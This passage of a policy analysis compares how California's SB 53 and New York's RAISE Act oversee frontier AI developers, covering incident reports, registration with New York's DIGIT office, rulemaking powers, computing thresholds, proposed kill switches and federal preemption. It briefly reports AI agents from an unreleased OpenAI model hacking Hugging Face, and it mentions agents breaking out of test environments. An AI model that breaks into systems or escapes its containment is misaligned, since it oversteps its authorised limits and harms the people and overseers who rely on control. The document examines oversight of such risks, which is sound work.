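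The episode is better evidence against the law's definition of an incident than against Cal OES. Under the same definition, a large regulator with excellent engineers could not have demanded a report either. It would have needed the power to change the definition, which SB 53 gave to no one. Cal OES has a narrow power to write regulations, but it could not have used that power to widen the duty to report.

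The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can take companies to court. In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). He could sue even though SB 53 had not required an incident report. But lawsuits are slow. This one came about four months after the hack, far too late to help contain it, and a court will take longer still to decide what OpenAI should have done.

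Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for SB 53's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 eases this problem, they say, by producing evidence that later laws can use. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose what they do. On this view, a regulator with strong powers would be premature, since nobody yet knows which rules it should enforce.

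Scott Singer, the lead writer, and two of his colleagues also worked on the 2025 California report, and another contributor now works at Cal OES. But the writers describe SB 53 as only a first step. They think California still needs to strengthen its system for testing and assessing models, make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

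Their argument works best for what companies publish. Researchers, journalists and rival companies can read a frontier AI framework or a transparency report, compare it with how the model behaves, and complain when the two don't match. So a transparency law can achieve a lot with a small office, provided the Attorney General sues a few companies that lie or ignore their own frameworks.

It works much less well for incident reports and internal-use risk summaries. The public has no right to see either, so outside researchers can't find the mistakes in them. If Cal OES doesn't question a company's summary, quite possibly nobody will. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify what companies tell them, but the statute is weaker than that suggests. It gives Cal OES no express power to demand the evidence behind an incident report, and it doesn't require anyone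 to review the internal-use summaries. California most needs an active regulator for these confidential filings, but at present it has only a cybersecurity center with a submission portal.

### The proposals of 2026

Some Californians already wanted a dedicated regulator before the Hugging Face incident. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the Legislature on fiscal matters, reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. The commission would be much more independent than the Board of Frontier Models.

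After the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom signed two bills that brought private checkers back into the state's plans. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which will assess AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

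Newsom followed this on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). It gives GovOps until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete its first tasks under the auditor law. GovOps has thus regained part of the auditing role it lost with the veto.

The order also told GovOps to consult Cal OES and national experts and to advise on changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. Newsom wanted advice on at least these four ideas:

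- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits
- having independent checks on the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organization regularly testing that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, such as the recent ones

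Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The "kill switch" resembles the bill's shutdown requirement, and the new verification has much the same purpose as the bill's annual audits.

GovOps's recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than the order and, on some points, further than SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), GovOps recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without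 human input. Newsweek reported that companies would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents, down from 15 days, and 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks.

The standards would address one of Newsom's 2024 objections because they would apply beyond the largest developers. They would also raise again the question of who should write and update them, which his veto message did not address. That job was once meant for the Frontier Model Division.

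Newsom's announcement gives the shutdown power to "the state", but its list of proposals does not name the office that would use it, which is a large gap. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, whereas the new proposal refers to an immediate order. GovOps, which drafted the recommendations, is an administrative agency with no emergency role. Cal OES is used to acting at short notice, but somebody would have to judge within hours whether a model was dangerous enough to justify cutting off everyone who depended on it, and reading quarterly summaries is poor preparation for that. A shutdown would also be technically complicated. Newsweek describes the proposed "kill switch" as several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off control.

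None of these recommendations can become law without the Legislature, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Cal OES's first annual report on incidents is due around the same time, though it can cover only reported incidents.

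## How did New York's office come about, and what may it do?

The RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 created no oversight office. Developers would have reported to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, New York's nearest equivalent to Cal OES. The office in DFS came out of a deal Governor Hochul made with the legislature later that year.

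### The June 2025 bill

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. It gave large developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to both bodies, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. The term covered known or suspected critical harm and events that only made such harm more likely, such as a failure of a model's controls or the release of its weights. Developers would have had to report some near misses that the final Act leaves out.

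Another advantage of the arrangement was that the Attorney General, who could sue, would have received every report directly and at the same time as the emergency officials. But the bill set up no specialist unit at either office to read the reports.

Critics concentrated on the bill's wording. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who called some key definitions "overly broad/unclear" and warned that the ambiguity could make compliance harder and let regulators apply the law arbitrarily. Bores defended the bill by noting that many major AI companies had already voluntarily promised to write safety plans. Clark's warning matters more now because the final Act leaves rules for a regulator to write.

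### The deal in December

On 19 December 2025, Hochul signed the June bill unchanged. Her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quote, recorded her agreement with the legislature to amend it, so the new office had been promised but not yet created. That same day, Gounardes and Bores nevertheless described the office as part of the law in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). They said it would enforce the law, write rules, charge fees and publish an annual report on AI safety.

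Gounardes introduced the amending bill, S8828, on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. S8828 moved the law's effective date to 1 January 2027. The June version was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law (New York State Senate, 2026), which was 19 March, counting from 19 December. It therefore seems to have been formally in force for about a week before Hochul signed the amendment.

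The amendment also changed the test for a large developer from computing to revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as a narrowing. The change matters to the office because only large developers have to register.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist office | None | An office within DFS |
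| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | The DFS office |
| Test for a "large" developer | Based on computing | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Registration with the state | None | Required of large frontier developers |
| Start date | Ninetieth day after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Hochul had tempered the bill after aggressive lobbying by technology companies, and that DFS would oversee developers less broadly than the sponsors had hoped. But Gounardes called the outcome "an enormous win", and he and Bores listed the dedicated office first among the points on which New York's law went further than California's. Both accounts are fair, because the companies got narrower duties and the sponsors got a permanent regulator that their bill had lacked.

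The reason for putting the regulator in DFS is harder to find. An office that can write rules would help with Hochul's complaint that the bill wasn't specific enough, but it could have sat in several departments. Gounardes and Bores gave no reason in their announcement. Kaitlin Asrow, then the acting superintendent of financial services, could have explained the choice at a budget hearing two months later, but *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026) has only two sentences on the new office and does not mention the RAISE Act.

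Likely reasons for choosing DFS include its experience in writing regulations and charging the firms it oversees. It also has a reputation for aggressively enforcing its cybersecurity rules, which the law firm Jones Walker mentioned when comparing New York's choice with California's. Another likely reason is that the governor chooses the superintendent. The June bill would have sent developers' reports to the independently elected Attorney General as well as to the governor's own officials, whereas under the deal they go first to DFS, which answers to the governor.

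### What the office must do and what it may do

S8828 put the rewritten Act into article 44-B of New York's General Business Law. Section 1420 defines "the office" as an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent and is responsible for implementing the article. Several later sections set out the office's duties and powers.

| Subject | The office must | The office may |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents (§1422) | Provide a way to report them; review every report from a developer; consider sending reports to the Attorney General | Review reports from the public; pass reports to other government bodies |
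| Internal-use risk summaries (§1422) | Provide a confidential way to submit them; limit access to authorized staff; consider sending them to the Attorney General | Agree to a schedule other than every three months; pass summaries to other government bodies |
| Annual report (§1422) | Produce one each year from 1 January 2028 | Recommend changes to the Act |
| Registration (§1428) | Publish a list of the large developers that have filed | Decide the form of the statement and ask for more information; impose penalties after a hearing |
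| Rules (§1429) | – | Adopt regulations to implement the Act |

The 72 hours for reporting an incident can start once the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, even if it isn't certain. A company therefore can't wait for an internal investigation to end before reporting, and the office should expect first reports to be short and partly wrong. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, but §1422 doesn't require it to. If a company says little in its first report and never updates it, the office will have to rely on persuasion or on any follow-up duty it has created by regulation.

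Unlike Cal OES, the New York office must consider sending reports and summaries to the Attorney General. The Act lists factors for decisions about sharing, such as the severity of the incident and any continuing risk. This is still weaker than the June bill, because the office could decide not to share a report and leave the Attorney General unaware that it existed.

The office may also share reports with "other governmental entities", which aren't limited to those in New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. The summaries of in-house risks would be especially worth sharing, because developers have to publish transparency reports only when they deploy a model to outsiders. Narayan points out that most of the OpenAI agents that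 hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were instances of a research model that the company had never released.

As in California, the office has no duty to review the summaries. The clause that exempts them from New York's public-records law contains a drafting error. It refers to assessments under §1421, but developers submit the summaries under §1422. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, but someone seeking a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

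The annual report from New York's office has a wider scope than the one Cal OES must write. It will cover incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, but must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a local radio station's account of the governor's plans, calls the report public. But the Act only requires the office to send it to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two technology committees.

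### Is registration a licence?

Registration resembles a licence, because filing the disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs are conditions of operating in New York. Section 1428 applies even to a model that operates only "in part" in the state, so a company based in California that sells access to its model in New York would almost certainly need to file.

The statement itself is mostly about who the company is:

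- its identity and every name under which it does business
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- its significant owners
- three people who can answer questions from the office or other government bodies

The ownership disclosure rules are much stricter for private companies. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more, or has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, and most large public companies have none. A private developer that goes public will therefore no longer have to name most of the owners it had listed.

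Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. They don't have to describe their models or discuss safety in it.

Article 44-B does not give the office the power to license AI developers. A licensing agency measures each application against a standard, and it can usually refuse permission to operate, attach conditions or revoke it later. DFS has this power over virtual currency firms, which it licenses and then supervises. Article 44-B sets no safety test for the disclosure statement, no waiting period, and no procedure for approving, refusing or revoking the statement. A developer that files a complete and truthful statement and pays its share has met the conditions of §1428, even if officials have read its incident reports and believe its model is dangerous.

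The office prescribes the form of the statement, so it can probably reject an incomplete one, such as a statement that leaves out an owner or a contact. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and officials might use that phrase to ask for more, such as a copy of the developer's safety framework or a list of the models it uses in-house. A developer that refused would arguably have no valid statement on file and so no right to operate in the state. But once the developer had supplied the document, the office would have no basis in §1428 for objecting to its contents. Using a regulation to turn the filing into a safety review would be risky, because a court could easily decide that the legislature had authorized only a register.

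Even the ban on operating without a statement has limited force. The office's own penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue a large developer can have. The Act doesn't expressly allow the office to order an unregistered company to stop. The penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", but the Act never defines that term. The legislature presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

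The register should still be useful. When something goes wrong, officials will have the names of three people to call, and after a takeover they will learn who the new owners are. Anyone will be able to check whether a well-known company is missing from the public list. Outsiders may also be able to learn who owns the private developers. The Act forbids the office to publish the contact details with the list and exempts incident reports from the public-records law, but it has no similar exemption for the rest of the disclosure statement.

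But the list won't include everyone with duties under the Act, because smaller frontier developers don't have to register. A new company with billions in investment and hardly any revenue could train a very powerful model, and the office might first hear from it after an accident.

### How the office became DIGIT

Hochul proposed DIGIT in her January 2026 State of the State agenda as part of a general plan for online safety. In February, Asrow told legislators that DIGIT would be a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". She introduced it while discussing consumers who use online tools to work, pay bills and keep in touch with friends and family. A listener new to the subject would not have guessed from her testimony that the office would also receive confidential reports about AI systems escaping human control.

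By September the two plans had merged. Hochul's administration was telling developers to register with DIGIT and send it their incident reports, according to WRFA.

The combination leaves open how independent DIGIT will be. Asrow described it as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS", which suggests that DFS supplies money, premises and staff but leaves DIGIT to make its own decisions. That can't be quite right for its work under the RAISE Act, because the office must be within DFS and report to the superintendent. If DIGIT and the superintendent disagreed about how to handle an incident, the superintendent would have the stronger legal position.

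DIGIT's powers under the RAISE Act (article 44-B) apply only to frontier developers and their models. It couldn't use them to make a social media company register, or to demand reports from a business that uses someone else's chatbot. It will need powers from other laws for the rest of its digital remit. That wider remit could also give DIGIT conflicting aims. Asrow said that DIGIT would protect New Yorkers while reinforcing the state's standing as a place that "values and invests in cutting edge innovation". Those aims will conflict whenever a developer argues that a proposed rule would slow it down.

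WRFA reports that, straight after signing the Act, Hochul brought together DFS, the state's Office of Information Technology Services and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services to carry it out. The emergency division kept a part in the work after losing its place in the statute. DFS staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI began the work before DIGIT's first full-time hire in September.

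DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, giving large developers just over seven weeks to file before the 1 January 2027 deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office's duty to publish the list of filers also starts on 1 January. The Act sets no deadline for the first list, so the public may have to wait to learn who has registered.

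Hochul has said she wants to build on the Act. In September she told reporters the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems, Spangler reported. Article 44-B does not currently let DIGIT order a shutdown, so this would probably need new legislation. A White House official replied to Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. That complaint has some merit when it comes to registration, because Illinois's law also provides for it and takes effect on the same day as New York's. But the state laws mostly duplicate one another, and filing similar forms in two places is a small burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

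### Does frontier AI belong with a financial regulator?

The best argument for DFS is its record with another new technology. New York began to license virtual currency firms when most governments were unfamiliar with them, and Fortune (2023) later called DFS "a leading crypto regulator in the U.S." Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman, told the magazine that DFS was "the most effective and exacting regulator". Asrow, who ran that work for four years before leading the department, told legislators that she had tripled the size of the virtual currency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. She was describing her own achievements, but a department that has done these things knows how to build a specialist team and deal with companies that understand the technology better than it does.

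DFS also regulates cybersecurity. In November 2025 it finished phasing in amendments to its security standards for the firms it oversees, and it issued guidance on risks from outside suppliers. Some of this experience applies directly to AI developers. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and staff who have spent years checking how banks protect their data should be able to tell a serious answer from a vague one. DFS also has an online system for filings and examinations, so it didn't have to learn how to run a registration portal.

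Another advantage is that DFS sees how AI affects the companies that use it or are attacked with it. DFS has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model may be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. If criminals began using a particular model against New York banks, DFS might hear about it from the banks before the developer filed anything.

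DFS achieved its results in regulating virtual currency with powers that DIGIT lacks. DFS licenses virtual currency firms, examines them and can take enforcement action itself, while DIGIT mostly receives documents from AI developers. Experienced examiners are much less valuable to DIGIT because it has no express power to examine anyone. The virtual currency record therefore shows what DFS might do under a stronger law, but is weak evidence of what it will do under this one.

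The other objection is that AI safety is a different subject from the department's usual work. Three days before Hochul signed the Act, the New York State Department of Financial Services (2025) testified at an Assembly hearing about AI in insurance underwriting and pricing. It named bias, discrimination, data privacy and cybersecurity among the risks of AI. Its guidance covered how insurers set prices with AI, how virtual currency firms use it to handle complaints, and how regulated companies should protect themselves from attacks that involve it. This is sensible work for a financial regulator, but it deals with AI in financial companies, while the RAISE Act deals with the developers of the most powerful models and the risk of disasters that could kill dozens of people.

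The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct by a model, and only some of it overlaps with DFS's experience. DFS has relevant experience with cyberattacks, extortion and theft carried out without human oversight, since banks and insurers are frequent targets of these crimes. It has almost none with expert help for biological or nuclear weapons, or with models that evade their developer's control. To oversee that last risk, an official would need to understand how developers train, test and monitor their systems. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that the state has put its new research center for testing powerful AI systems at Binghamton University. The knowledge such an official needs will therefore develop mostly outside DFS at first.

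DFS also has many other responsibilities. In February, Asrow listed her priorities as affordability, innovation and stability, and much of her testimony dealt with the price of car, home and health insurance, which affects nearly every voter each month. A superintendent under pressure over premiums could easily neglect a small office whose main product is a yearly report. DIGIT's separate name and its income from developers offer some protection, but a superintendent who lost interest could still leave it with little influence.

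There could also be friction with the Attorney General. In 2023 Torres feared that a proposed crypto bill would start a fight over jurisdiction between DFS and another state agency. The RAISE Act sends reports to DIGIT but gives the Attorney General most of the power to sue. Both will also suggest new policy. DIGIT will do so in its annual reports, and StateScoop reported that the Attorney General's new AI unit will make its own proposals. Legislators may welcome two opinions, but developers could try to exploit any disagreement between the two offices.

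On balance, DFS is a reasonable choice for registration and cybersecurity and a poor one for the rest of the job, but the legislature had no perfect alternative. The Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which the legislature chose in June 2025, would have been better able to respond to a biological attack but less able to write rules for companies. The deal still allows the division a role, because DIGIT may forward it any incident report, but someone at DFS would first have to read the report and recognize how serious it was.

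## Who can write or change the rules?

DIGIT may write rules on many subjects under the RAISE Act, but it can't change which models the Act covers, and no California official can change which models SB 53 covers. Both statutes set the threshold at 10^26 operations, so only new legislation can change it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required GovOps to reconsider its threshold every year, and until September 2025 the drafts of SB 53 gave California's Attorney General a similar power.

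### What each body may write

| Measure | Who acts | What they may write | Deadline | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | GovOps, with the board's approval | Regulations that reset the computing thresholds | 1 January 2027, then every year | The minimum training costs stay in the statute |
| SB 1047 | GovOps, with the board's approval | Regulations that bind auditors | 1 January 2027, then every year | Consistent with federal guidance |
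| SB 1047 | GovOps, with the board's approval | Guidance on preventing critical harms | 1 January 2027, then every year | Consistent with federal guidance; developers need only consider it |
| SB 53 | Cal OES | Regulations that designate a federal standard for incident reporting | None | The standard must be about as strict as SB 53 or stricter |
| SB 53 | Department of Technology | Recommendations on three definitions | 1 January 2027, then every year | Not binding |
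| RAISE Act | DIGIT | Regulations to implement the Act, possibly with extra reporting duties | None | Must fit the Act's text and purpose |
| RAISE Act | DIGIT | Regulations that designate a federal standard for incident reporting | None | The standard must be about as strict as the RAISE Act or stricter |
| RAISE Act | DIGIT | Recommended changes to the Act | 1 January 2028, then every year | Not binding |

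The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required GovOps to write new thresholds, audit rules and guidance. The thresholds would have had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. GovOps would also have had to consider comparable federal thresholds and hear from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. Its audit rules and guidance would have had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, so California could have added to federal guidance but not contradicted it.

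SB 53 delegates much less. The Department of Technology can only advise, though its advice can cover more than GovOps's regulations would have. GovOps could have changed only the number of operations. The department may recommend a test based on what a model can do, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). If Congress or a federal agency adopts its own definition, the department must align its recommendations with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

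When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed these yearly recommendations under "Responsiveness", but the Legislature doesn't have to vote on them or even reply. The law also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that deals specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

New York's office has the broadest rulemaking power now in law. Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) authorizes it to adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the Act. The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include requiring information about what happens after a critical safety incident and requiring frontier AI frameworks to be sent to the office.

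A large developer currently has to publish its framework only on its own website, so a rule could at least save officials from searching for changes. A rule could also require a follow-up report after an incident, which the Act leaves optional. DIGIT could go further and require developers to report near misses, such as an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment without hurting anyone. This would add a new duty without changing the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES has no comparable power.

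Developers might challenge such a rule by arguing that permission to "consider" new requirements is not permission to impose them, although a court would probably reject that reading as pointless. A more serious limit comes from *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down a state council's smoking restrictions because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. DIGIT would be fairly safe making rules about reporting and publication, which the Act mentions, but it would struggle to defend rules about how developers test their models or when they must stop using them.

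As of early December 2026, DFS does not appear to have proposed any regulations under the Act. DIGIT didn't need one to open registration, because the Act lets it prescribe the form of the disclosure statement. New York's ordinary procedure allows at least 60 days for public comment, so the Act will take effect on 1 January without any new regulations unless DFS uses an emergency procedure.

### The power California's Attorney General nearly had

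In July 2025, SB 53 still allowed the Attorney General to adopt regulations updating the definition of a "large developer". The term then meant anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, so a new definition would have changed which companies the law covered. The Attorney General could have made the first update by 1 January 2027 and further updates each year after that.

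Under the draft bill, the Attorney General could bring only well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI under the law, according to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). If poorer or less advanced developers seemed likely to create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal for dealing with them. Covering them would have required a new statute.

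The power was still in the 2 September version of the bill, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed it in the amendments of 5 September, in the last weeks of the session. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

Legislators required the Department of Technology to consider almost all the factors that the Attorney General would have had to consider, but called for a recommendation instead of a regulation.

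### A capable model below the threshold

The Assembly committee noted in September 2025 that more efficient training may reduce the computing needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. Tests might show, for example, that a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, including all later fine-tuning, can give as much help with a biological weapon as models trained with more than 10^26.

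| Law | Who could bring the model under it | How |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | GovOps and the board, if training cost enough | A regulation lowering the computing threshold |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The Attorney General, if the developer was well-resourced and at the frontier | A regulation redefining "large developer" |
| SB 53 as enacted | Only the Legislature | A new statute |
| RAISE Act | Only the legislature | A new statute |

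Under SB 1047, GovOps could have drafted a regulation lowering the computing threshold to, say, 4 × 10^25 operations, taken comments and sent it to the board. But a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and GovOps could not change that figure. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost $100 million. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would cost $50 million at the same price and stay outside the law however low GovOps set the computing threshold. It would be covered only if computing cost more than $2 per 10^18 operations.

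The cost test would have caused more trouble as computing became cheaper. Even a model trained with well over 10^26 operations could eventually have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the bill, and only the Legislature could have brought it back in. The bill adjusted the dollar figure for inflation, which would normally have raised it.

Some of SB 1047's duties applied before a model's training began. A regulation adopted after tests revealed the danger would have come too late for those duties, though it could still have affected the model's release and later use.

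The Attorney General's proposed power under SB 53 did not depend on a minimum training cost. The Attorney General could have lowered the computing threshold by regulation if a leading company had built the example model, but could only have sent a proposal to the Legislature if a small startup had built it.

Under the enacted SB 53, the Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold in the report due by 1 January 2027, but changing the threshold would take a bill passed by both houses and signed by the governor. Legislators needn't wait for the department, but an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but it would need a two-thirds vote in each house.

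In the meantime, the state could hear about the model in two ways. The California Legislature encouraged, but did not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover dangers from any foundation model, not just frontier models. So if the developer already counts as a frontier developer because of another model, its risk staff are protected when they warn the Attorney General about the smaller one. SB 53 wouldn't protect staff at a company whose only model was the one in this example, though California's general whistleblower law might.

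DIGIT couldn't lower New York's threshold either, because a rule that implements the Act can't contradict its definitions. It could probably clarify how to count operations. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and its developer trains it on the results. The Act counts computing for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make clear whether that includes the operations that generate the attempts. A rule on this could decide borderline cases, but it couldn't extend the Act to a model that used 5 × 10^25 operations on any method of counting.

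DIGIT's first formal chance to recommend a change is its January 2028 report, a year after California's. New York's legislature could act sooner. S8828 took only 11 weeks from introduction to signature, although the governor and the sponsors had already agreed on its terms.

The European Union has a more flexible arrangement. According to the working group's report, in a passage the Assembly committee quoted in September, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The example would already exceed that threshold. The regulator can also consider other evidence, such as a model's capabilities and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangerous models below the threshold.

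### Following a federal standard instead

Both states allow a developer to meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. The procedure is nearly the same in each:

1. Cal OES or DIGIT adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's incident-reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
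2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the state office.
3. The developer then complies with the state duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short of the federal standard, it breaks state law.
4. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the regulation. The office must revoke it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

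The states can designate guidance as well as law, so a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable against a large developer that chose to follow it. A developer that declared it would follow the guidance and then ignored it would risk a state penalty, even if the federal government had no power to impose one.

The main difference is that New York requires a developer using this route to send DIGIT a copy of any incident report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. SB 53 has no such requirement, and it states that a federal standard can qualify without requiring reports to California. If Cal OES designated such a standard, it could stop hearing about incidents from the developers that adopted it. Its annual report, which covers only incidents it has reviewed, would omit those incidents. The Attorney General could still sue a developer that failed to report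 to federal authorities, but would have more trouble learning of the failure.

Designation is optional, so Cal OES could avoid this by not designating any standard that kept the state uninformed. DIGIT might also send its copies to California through the interstate channel Narayan proposes.

The states' different deadlines could also mean that a federal rule qualifies in only one of them. A rule that gave developers 10 days to report would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours, so Cal OES could probably designate it, while DIGIT probably couldn't. Neither state lets a federal standard replace the summaries of risk from in-house use, so large developers would keep sending those to both offices.

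Neither office appears to have proposed a designation by early December 2026. They have little to choose from, because Congress has not enacted a law on incident reporting by frontier developers. The Assembly committee thought in September 2025 that California's provision might lay the groundwork for a national standard, but federal officials would have to write one.

### Should officials be able to move the threshold?

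Both sides of this argument accept that the definitions will become outdated, but they disagree about who should update them. Newsom called adaptability "critical" in his veto message, and his working group recommended thresholds that policymakers could readily update.

Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the Attorney General's proposed power in July 2025. It cited the working group's advice to create mechanisms for revising the threshold numbers and, if necessary, replacing the metric. It also stressed that the power would extend only to well-resourced frontier developers. Wiener made a similar argument in the September floor analysis, presenting the power as a way to keep up with technological change.

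The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wanted the Legislature to keep control of major policy decisions. They warned against letting other bodies, "particularly ones without subject matter expertise", redefine the law's scope without enough public input or oversight. They wrote that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law.

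Critics exaggerated when they called the Attorney General's authority unchecked. The draft listed the factors to consider, excluded smaller developers and would have required a public rulemaking, and companies could have challenged the resulting rules in court. The Attorney General is also elected and so answers to voters. The objection about expertise was fairer, because the office employs mainly lawyers and would have needed technical advice to judge what a given amount of computing could produce.

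The trade groups also found a weakness in the draft, which allowed the Attorney General to update the definition every year but didn't require a review. The office could therefore have left the threshold unchanged for five years. The groups suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might do more to keep the law current, but they did not commit to that solution. SB 1047 had dealt with the problem by giving GovOps a deadline.

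A movable threshold is also a problem for companies because they plan large training runs well in advance. A developer could start training a model outside the law and find that a new regulation covered it before release. Under the July draft, the Attorney General was to aim for definitions that developers could apply before training. This favours definitions based on the amount of computing, which a company can estimate in advance, over those based on capability, which it can measure only once the model exists. A definition that tracks danger more closely may make it harder to know beforehand who has to comply.

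The case for delegation is strongest when the change is a new number. Halving a computing threshold because training has become more efficient is a technical adjustment, and developers release major models too often to wait for a process that may take a year or more. Replacing the computing threshold with a test of capability would change what the law is about, and legislators have a better claim to make that choice. The July draft came close to dividing authority this way, and a compulsory yearly review would have improved it. Even then, the Attorney General could not have changed the definition of a critical safety incident that left the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53.

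### What Washington could change

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a principle called preemption. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress barred the states from regulating frontier developers, Cal OES and DIGIT could lose the reports they receive and their power to write rules.

In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to begin a proceeding on a federal reporting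 and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order can't override state laws by itself, because a president can't repeal a state statute.

A successful lawsuit could remove a state's power to demand reports, regardless of its filing rules. This risk may matter most to DIGIT, because federal lawyers could also challenge each new reporting duty it created. Cal OES can't create such duties, so in California any new ones would have to come from the Legislature.

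An FCC standard might displace the states' reporting duties if the courts accepted that the FCC had authority over AI models, which is doubtful. If the courts found that it could not override state law but left the standard in place, Cal OES and DIGIT could consider designating it, provided that it covered critical safety incidents and was strict enough.

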